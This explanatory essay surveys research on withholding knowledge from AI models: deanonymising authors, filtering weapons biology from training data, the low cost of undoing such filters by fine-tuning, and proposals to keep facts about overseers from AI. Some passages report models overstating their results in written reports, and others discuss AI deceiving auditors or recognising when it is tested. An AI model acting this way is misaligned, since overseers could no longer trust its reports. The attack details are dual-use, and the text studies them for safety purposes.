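The search may not be necessary. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. One set of texts was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews.

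It also gave the correct username for 31 per cent of a set of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2 per cent for those who had not posted there. On the recent public texts, answers with a stated confidence of 25 per cent or more were right 87 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore tell which answers to trust, much as with the census blocks.

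The models rely on subject matter as well as style. For each of 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 saw only topic keywords and had to suggest two researchers who worked on that topic. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 per cent of cases, and in 53 per cent when it saw the title and abstract. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote the paper, it succeeded in 76 per cent. Much of its success therefore came from having learned in training who works on what. Developers who remove a subject from the training data face a related problem, because a model may be able to infer what is missing from what remains.

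People who have published little are much harder to identify. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated unfamiliar. Machine-learning researchers have probably left more writing in the training data than most people, so the 55 per cent may not be typical of the public.

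A statistical agency can add errors to its tables or stop answering questions, but someone who posts a comment has fewer options. Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to disguise their authors' style. Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors fell from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7 to 31.4 per cent on research papers, where the subject still revealed who wrote them. The models rarely refused, and even the one that refused most often did so for fewer than 2 per cent of requests. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data, but it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

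## Language models trained without dangerous knowledge

Developers can choose what text to train their next model on. A model trained without any text about a dangerous subject should be unable to explain it, however cleverly a user asks. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous questions and answers, but people who download a model can remove the block or train the model further, and the developer can't take their copies back.

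### Filtering by document

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tests data filtering on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter has two stages. The first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspect terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive areas of biology. More than 90 per cent of documents pass at this stage. In the second, a small model trained partly on examples labelled by experts checks the remaining documents, and the filter removes those it classes as sensitive. This second check keeps harmless documents that contain suspect terms, such as a news story about a flu outbreak. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

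The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. For one version, the team filtered the data using only the list of terms and removed every document the list caught, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the first batch and 9.36 per cent in the second. For another, the team filtered the first batch the same way but used both stages on the second, removing 4.96 per cent of its documents.

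The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Random guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent on average, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model sees no options and the researchers check which answer it rates most probable.

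The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but better than models that had unlearned the subject after training. The team found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability.

These models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and used the rest of the budget for more filtering experiments. A model with much more general knowledge might be better at inferring what the filter removed.

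### Why removal after training is easier to undo

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and then try to suppress its knowledge of a subject. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this kind, trains the model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal activity. It did about as well as filtering when an attacker could only ask the model questions.

The gap appeared when the team trained the models further, as someone with a downloaded copy could. They trained each model on the 24,453 sensitive documents twice, about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

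In another experiment, the team trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. The articles could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models must have had it all along. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier researchers who describe the effect of late training like circuit breaking as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. An attacker can remove a wrapper with a little data on almost any subject, but a filtered model has to learn the biology from documents that teach it.

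The team also tried something like a cover story, using a language model to rewrite the sensitive documents with false information and adding the results to the training data. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts later, but often raised their scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

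### What a filtered model can still read

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its context. The team tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented most such answers, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. No combination held up against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

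This is a serious limit for AI agents because they can search the web. The team argues that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing when one page states the answer plainly, but less so when an agent can read hundreds of papers, pick out the ones that matter and explain them to a beginner, which is much of what an expert adviser would do.

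The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could put sensitive documents in a separate library and let the model search them only for trusted users, much as the intelligence agencies' retrieval systems do.

### Filtering by word, and active suppression

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses sensitive sentences in documents about something else. Models can learn from such scattered text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words). They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with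 a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in subjects less related to medicine.

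The method needs accurate labels for an enormous number of words, and even a small rise in labelling errors made it much less effective. Rathi and Radford got their labels with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the world's most capable model wouldn't have that advantage. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter missed.

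Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models to be bad at medicine. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical quarter of the removed documents.

They then trained each model on medical articles until it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion parameters, this took the following amounts of text:

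| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made document filtering about 20 times harder to undo, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to train the model, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that an attacker could undo every method on a small budget. When they continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, suppression ended up no better than token filtering.

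These amounts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford also found a smaller advantage for document filtering, which took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as unlearning, while token filtering took 13 times as much. The two studies used different subjects, models and tests, and a model may recover the vocabulary and style of medical articles well before it recovers the facts. Even so, the results suggest document filters won't always be as durable as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

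### The price of undoing a filter

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable documents could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien's team had anticipated this, reasoning that someone who can run 100 steps of training can usually run thousands. They think getting the documents would be the main obstacle. WMDP's questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take expertise that most attackers lack.

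Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, and biologists use them to predict things such as the effect of a mutation. The removal made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good with others. But the missing sequences are in public databases, and further training on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

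The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. For small models, the filter protected an objective secret that other people had already published, so it could delay an attacker only for as long as it took to download the data and run the training.

### What developers say they filter

Outsiders know little about how much the leading companies filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, calling them "incredibly secretive" about this data, partly because of competition and copyright. OpenAI has said it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the training data of an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes limits on capabilities among the common safeguards its members use or are researching.

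For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Filtering reduced the models' advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent and preserved their useful abilities.

Filtering is better documented in specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, trained it without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

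Developers of general models may say they filtered their data for safety without having removed dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual material and personal details, and leaves detection "for individual harms" to the future. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

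Companies also have a commercial reason to filter narrowly, because the biology that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines. Removing only documents about weapons leaves most of the underlying science in place, but removing the science too would make the model much less useful to researchers. Developers could avoid some of this loss by releasing a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users, as Rathi and Radford suggest. They found that a developer could add the missing material back without training a new model from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version.

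### Limiting the rank of a model's weights

A single model could also keep all its knowledge but have less of it available for some requests. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply least privilege this way. A monitor collects information about each request, such as the user's role or how uncertain the model is. An allocator uses this information to set a privilege level, and an enforcer limits the model's calculations to that level.

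The enforcer works on the weight matrices, the grids of numbers that a model uses to turn one list of numbers into another. The team replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and trains them so that the model still works when it uses only part of each. At privilege level g, the model uses the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B_g A_g

This limits the rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions in which its output can vary) to g. Raising g adds directions without removing any, and the highest setting restores the full model.

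For example, let the columns of B be (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the rows of A be (1, 1) and (1, −1). At g = 1, the model adds the two input numbers and multiplies the column (2, 1) by the total. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both add up to 4 and give (8, 4), so no later calculation that receives only this output can determine which input produced it. At g = 2, the model also multiplies the column (0, 1) by the first input number minus the second and adds the result, so the outputs become (8, 6) and (8, 2).

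Rauba and colleagues tested a model with about 1 billion parameters on puzzles such as checking whether brackets match. As they lowered the rank, it failed on hard puzzles before easy ones. In another model, with 0.5 billion parameters, they lowered the rank only in selected parts. Some settings reduced its scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, but not in other subjects. They also report that at low rank they could no longer recover the suppressed information from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the method does more than make the model decline to answer.

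These tests did not include dangerous knowledge or a determined attacker, and the team warns that clever prompts or further training might recover what the method suppresses. Someone who has the weights has all of B and A and can choose the highest setting. The allocator is also a weak point, because the most efficient allocator raised the privilege level when the model was uncertain. That makes sense for puzzles but could give the most access to someone asking a hard question about weapons. A secure allocator would have to judge whether the user should have an answer, and an attacker could try to mislead it.

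### Whether ignorance makes refusals worse

A model may need to know a dangerous subject to recognise which questions to refuse, just as Feynman thought the Oak Ridge staff needed to know the physics behind their safety rules. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called token inoculation, which keeps the dangerous knowledge and trains the model not to use it.

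In one study, researchers took finished models and trained them further on biology documents, with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. The models then practised on hazardous questions, learning to answer when the marker came before the answer and to refuse when it was absent. The company running the model never inserts the marker, so the model refuses its users' hazardous questions.

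In a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the hazardous questions in WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent. This is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The model's average score on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. When the team trained the same model only to refuse, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 1.9 per cent, but the average on the other subjects fell to 47.9 per cent.

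To test whether the knowledge itself helped, the team varied the share of hazardous practice questions that had correct answers, from 30 to 100 per cent. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones about viruses. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.54, where 1 means the two always rose together. This result came from one model, although a second version of the test, with longer answers, gave 0.68. The team controlled the share of correct answers, not the knowledge each model ended up with, so other differences between the models may explain part of the effect.

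Knowing the marker doesn't help an ordinary user. When the team typed it into the questions, the model refused slightly more often. The marker works only at the start of the model's answer, where the company's software controls the text. But anyone with the weights can put it there, so Lee and colleagues say the method can't protect an open-weight model.

Rathi and Radford found contrary evidence when they trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. But models with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

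Both findings could be right, because the models had to make different distinctions. Rathi and Radford's models had to refuse everything medical, which they could do by detecting unfamiliar words. The same models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. Lee and colleagues' models had to separate dangerous questions about viruses from harmless ones, which requires some knowledge of viruses. A developer who is willing to have the model refuse a whole field may therefore lose little by filtering it out of the training data, but one who wants the model to help with most of the field probably needs the model to understand it.

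An ignorant model might also miss a danger in a document it is given, and help where a better-informed model would have refused. Circuit breaking reduced this kind of help in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models in that study had not been trained to refuse requests, so the experiment can't show whether knowledge would have made them more careful.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. O'Brien's team suggests that a model can be abusive or obey a harmful request without any precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Technical facts come from a small part of the training data, which a filter can find.

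### Filters as tools of censorship

Filters that remove weapons research from training data can also remove records of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety methods work equally well for whoever decides what counts as harmful. They cite a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". These lists are much like the one used in the first stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter. They also cite studies in which Western models gave censored responses to users writing in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had already shaped the text available for training.

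Filtering training data takes a censor more work than training a model to refuse, but it lasts longer and is harder to notice. Users who get a refusal can tell that someone has forbidden the subject, and they may find a way round it. A model trained without any text about an event can't reveal it, however users phrase their questions, and the omission may look like an ordinary gap in its knowledge. The distinction between facts and attitudes would also help a censor, since names and dates should be easier to filter out than a general sympathy for dissent.

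Limiting privileges for each request could make censorship more selective. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that their method could support "opaque censorship" and discriminatory levels of access. Two people could ask the same model the same question and get different answers, without either knowing that the operator had set different limits for them.

Publishing another keyword list gives censors little, because such lists are much older than language models. Token filtering and suppression during training may help censors more, because those methods remove a subject more thoroughly. Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They recommend independent audits and competition between models, so that people can compare the knowledge in different models.

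Audits would be easier if developers published what they removed, but publishing this could be dangerous when the subject is weapons. Like the bibliography from the Livermore experiment, a list of filtered documents would direct readers to the useful publications. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its code and models but not the documents it had filtered out. A developer could publish the subjects it filters and the share of documents it removes, and let auditors inspect the documents in private. The public would then have to trust the auditors, and a government that wanted to censor models could appoint its own.

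## Tests of whether language models infer what was left out

A data filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave clues to it in other documents. A model trained on what remains might combine the clues, much as readers of a phone book and a staff list could work out what office XYZ did. Treutlein and colleagues ran the first direct test of this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). Instead of filtering data, they gave already trained models new clues through further training, then checked whether the models had learned what the clues implied.

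### Naming a hidden city

In the main experiments, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and one with a code name, such as "City 50337". One example put this city 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, 11,800 km from Santiago, leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually decides between them. The city was Paris, but no single example contained enough information to identify it.

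The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one and added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. They trained the model on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, then asked it what City 50337 was, with no distances in its context and no chance to reason in writing first. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, the other four from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

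Four other tasks used different kinds of clue:

| Task | What each example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | One distance or direction | Which city a code name stood for | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | One coin flip | How biased the coin was | Weak, but better than guessing |
| Functions | Usually one input and its output | The rule connecting them | Right for most simple rules |
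| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd | Each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right digit |

The coin task required the most aggregation. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent reliability, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. When asked, every model preferred the answer 80 per cent, whichever coin it had trained on. But models trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to sort 22 of 24 models correctly. The models had therefore picked up information that asking them for the answer would not have reliably revealed.

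A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To account for this, the researchers measured how often it gave the same answer about the other code names, and for multiple-choice questions they compared it with a model that had not seen the clues. When they put up to 200 of the examples in the context instead of training the model on them, GPT-3.5 failed at the city, coin and parity tasks. The fine-tuned model therefore probably learned the answer during training, rather than recalling its examples and solving the puzzle when asked.

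GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable because results varied between training runs and with the wording of the questions. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the final tests used only very well-known cities. Every example also included a note that a GPS company had given real cities code numbers, which indicated what kind of answer was needed. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, since that would take far more complex reasoning from clues scattered among irrelevant documents.

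### The birth-year tests

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found almost no ability to infer a missing fact from facts learned in training. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on statements about invented people. For example, it might learn that one person was born in 2010 and that another was born in the same year as the first. When asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5 per cent of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. With both statements in its context, it was right every time. Placing the two statements side by side in the training data raised the score only to 6 per cent, and four other models of similar or smaller size did about as badly.

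Larger models might have done better, but the tasks also differ in whether training encourages the inference. A model that has to predict thousands of distances predicts all of them better if it treats City 50337 as Paris. The birth-year model can memorize each statement, and drawing the conclusion wouldn't improve its predictions. Before the experiments, the models had also learned a great deal about Paris and nothing about XenoGlimmer.

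When Hu and colleagues trained the model to state two people's birth years before saying whether they matched, its accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom, its answers stayed close to chance. Models often have trouble using a relationship in the opposite direction from the one they learned.

### What the training changes

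Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined how fine-tuning on tasks like these changed the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In most cases, the fine-tuning added nearly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, even when the model was processing an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers also trained only a steering vector, without ordinary fine-tuning. For the city and function tasks, they added it wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

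Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of, for example, Tokyo, which it uses for questions about maps, food and language, and that training it to predict distances moves the code name towards that representation, so the model can answer the other questions too. However, the learned vector had little in common with the difference between the model's activity for the real name and for the code name, and repeating the training produced different vectors. Adjusting every layer of the model at once gave almost no success on the city task, while adjusting a single middle layer gave some. Testing only the first method would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model lacked the ability.

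If this explanation is right, the city experiment is weaker evidence about filtering than it first appears, because hiding a name is much easier to undo than removing the information itself. The model linked City 50337 to Paris, which its training data also described under its real name. A model trained without any text about Paris could perhaps have placed City 50337 on the map, but it would have had no information about French food to connect to it.

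### Recognising a described chatbot

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models could infer the explanation for an example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no samples of the chatbots' answers. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels. The researchers then put samples of one chatbot's answers in the context, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

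GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time after seeing one or more German answers. It did so 49 per cent of the time without seeing any, so part of the higher figure reflects a bias toward the name. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on answers in which more and more words began with vowels. A model that had first learned the description of Axolotl took four stages to reach a given level of this behaviour, while one without the description took seven. The description evidently made the behaviour easier to learn, although the model called itself Axolotl less often in the later stages. Imran and colleagues worry that a model could similarly use published descriptions of safety tests to recognise when it is being tested.

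Models can also infer general traits from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several examples. One model trained on insecure computer code could state that the code it wrote was insecure. Another, trained to name birds as a nineteenth-century writer would, began to behave as if it lived in that century.

The models in the city, birth-year and chatbot tests are all old now, and whenever researchers compared two models from the same company, the stronger one did better. Current models also reason at length in writing before they answer, which most of these tests didn't allow. Hu and colleagues' 93.5 per cent suggests that written reasoning can make a large difference. It also changes the problem for developers, because they can read it but can't easily detect a conclusion that a model reached silently during training.

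### Physics answers that nobody had published

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested what current models can work out when they have time and a computer. They collected 50 problems from experts in theoretical physics. As far as they knew, none of the answers was publicly available, and each was hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

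GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained errors. Without web search it solved 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5. One problem used notation that a person could understand only by looking up a particular paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

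Most of the problems extend published work. In one, the solver must calculate a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole, and an existing paper covers a five-dimensional version. The solver has to find or remember the paper, change its equations and write a program to solve them. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker models found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

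Each agent attempted the problems only once, so a difference of three between Astra's two scores could be chance. Some of the experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that this had leaked answers. But leaks seem unlikely to explain such high scores across so many areas of physics, especially on problems that the model got right and the expert got wrong.

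These answers resemble facts that a perfect filter has removed, because no document stated them. The models worked out more than nine in ten without looking anything up. But the methods for working them out were all still in the training data, and a filter for a whole subject would try to remove those too.

### Reinventing a training method

Models did much worse when they had to invent the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training language models that matched a recent human method they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated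 their results in their written reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

This was only one method, and another might have been easier to find, but other experiments had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, cut its agents off from the internet and had them look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every technique that worked resembled something already in the literature.

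Anthropic reports a more favourable result for AI. Its agents looked for training methods to correct ten known kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, much less than a normal research project would allow. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. These problems had a clear score, so an agent could try something, measure it and try again.

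### Deduction and experiment

These results suggest that a fact is harder to withhold if it follows from published theory than if someone has to discover it by experiment. Both kinds of fact are objective secrets, but a model can do a calculation wherever it runs, while it needs a laboratory, and usually someone to work in it, to measure how a chemical behaves.

The gap between 49 out of 50 and 15 per cent is weak evidence for this, because the two tests differ in too many ways. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as ones where known techniques extend a known result, whereas Epoch AI asked for an invention. The gap could reflect the difference between routine and original work rather than the need for experiments. Mathematics provides a partial check, since proofs can be highly original and need no experiments. AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including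 the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, so they can do at least some original work.

The models in Epoch AI's test ran plenty of experiments and still didn't find the idea, so a lack of experiments wasn't what held them back either. Anthropic's agents succeeded largely by experiment. Both sets of experiments ran entirely on a computer, so neither result shows how a model would do in biology or chemistry, where one attempt can take weeks and fail because of a technician's mistake.

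A better reason to expect a difference is the amount of text a developer would have to remove. To stop a model from deducing an answer in physics, the developer would have to filter out the underlying theory, which would remove most of what makes the model useful to physicists. Galison described the same problem for censors, who would end up hiding whole fields. A measurement may appear in only a few papers, and nobody can derive it from a textbook if those papers are gone. But the coin task shows how a measured fact can survive a filter. No example stated the coin's bias, so a filter for statements about bias would have let every flip through. To withhold an experimental result, a developer would therefore have to find the scattered observations that point to it as well as the papers that report it.

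Someone who wants to use a fact also has to know that it is right. A physicist can check a calculation by doing it a second way, but a model without the relevant experimental results might suggest ten procedures, one of which works, without being able to identify it. The newspaper reporter who researched hydrogen bombs in public libraries had the same problem. The overstated reports in Epoch AI's test suggest that the model's own confidence would be a poor guide. Withholding the results therefore protects against a user who can't test the suggestions, but much less against one with a good laboratory and enough time.

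### From these tests to filtered models

None of these studies removed dangerous knowledge from a model and then asked a capable version of that model to work it out again. Treutlein and colleagues supplied thousands of clues about each hidden fact, chosen so that together they determined the answer. The text that passes a real filter may contain too few clues, or contradictory ones. But it is also far more varied than lists of distances, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that this variety could help or hinder a model. The physics test gave models the full literature of the subject, so it doesn't show how well they would do if a developer had removed, for example, every paper on black holes and left the rest of physics.

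*Deep Ignorance* comes closer, because its models were trained on filtered data. Their chance-level scores suggest that they inferred little of what the filter removed. But those models were small and had no opportunity to reason before answering. A leading model could spend hours recalling related facts, combining them and running programs, as GPT-6 Astra did with the physics problems.

A direct test could use a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did when they filtered out medicine. A company would train two large models that differed only in whether their data included that subject, then give both the same time and tools to answer questions about it. The company would need to deny the filtered model web access and include some questions that people can answer by reasoning and others that depend on a measurement. The main obstacle is the expense of training a leading model a second time.

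## Proposals to keep facts about people and oversight from AI

Some proposals would withhold facts that an AI system could use against its own developers, whereas filters for weapons research withhold knowledge that a person could misuse with a model's help. A system whose aims differ from its developers' might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. To do this, it would need to know that it is an AI model, how training changes it, what its overseers want to see and how a test differs from real use. Knowing how they examine its internal workings would also help. Withholding much of this knowledge should make deception harder.

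### Auditing a transit design

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who want a very capable AI system to design the public transport of a new city. They aren't certain the system is safe, so they run it in isolation, first on data about an invented city and then on data about stranger ones. The designs look sensible, and the system supports them with arguments and measurements. The developers must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

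Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether developers should trust an AI's design for a transit system depends partly on whether the AI contains a model of humans. The developers want a good transit system, but with limited time and information they can only check whether a design looks good to them. An AI that has learned what people approve of can fit its designs to the people checking them. If the AI knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about the people checking its designs, it can't do this, so a design that looks good is more likely to be good.

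Suppose half of a system's designs are good and auditors approve nine in ten of the good ones. If the system has no information about the auditors, they might approve only one in ten of the bad designs, and 90 per cent of approved designs would be good. If the system has learned what impresses the auditors, they might approve nine in ten of the bad designs too. Only half of the approved designs would then be good, the same share as before the audit.

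Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. The more a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the more her mark reflects skill at passing rather than knowledge. Something similar happened at Anthropic, although there the developers fitted the model to the test themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like those in a safety test, which tempt an AI to do something unethical to reach its goal. Training on about 85 million tokens of these scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Three million tokens of conversations about users' own ethical dilemmas worked equally well on the test, and the resulting model behaved better in a broader assessment, a difference the test score alone would not have shown.

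An audit isn't completely independent even when the system has no human model. When auditors reject a design, the developers fix the system and try again, and over many rounds they tend to keep versions whose faults nobody has noticed. Kumar and Garrabrant think this effect is much weaker than it would be with a human model, because it occurs only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can fit every design to its judges.

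They also worry about bugs. While OpenAI was training GPT-2 on people's ratings, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The model could produce what the raters least wanted because the training signal contained detailed information about their preferences. The same bug in a system that only solves puzzles would probably just make it bad at puzzles.

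Knowledge of psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate people or predict which of its actions they would overlook. Outsiders might threaten things that people value in order to extort concessions from a system built to protect them. A detailed enough model of a person might even be able to suffer.

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual worlds, instead of on text and video made by people, as one way to avoid human models. The most capable systems since then have been language models, which learn mainly from what people have written.

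### Removing research on AI from the training data

A more modest proposal, from 2023, would keep language models but remove from their training data documents about how AI systems work and how developers check them. The crudest version would leave out the main online forums for AI safety and all published papers on machine learning. This might remove about 80 per cent of the relevant material, although that figure is a guess. The forums are a tiny part of a training set of trillions of tokens, so leaving them out should reduce a model's general ability only slightly. Leaving out the papers would reduce it more, since high-quality technical writing may improve a model's reasoning.

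Some authors already put a "canary string", a distinctive sequence of characters, in documents they want developers to exclude from training data. This works only if authors remember to add the string and developers search for it.

Many developers hope that AI will help with safety research, but a model can't do this well if it hasn't read any. Under the proposal, developers would train a model without this research, test it, and teach it the research only if it passes, much as an agency clears people before briefing them. The developers would still withhold the exact procedures they use to test such models.

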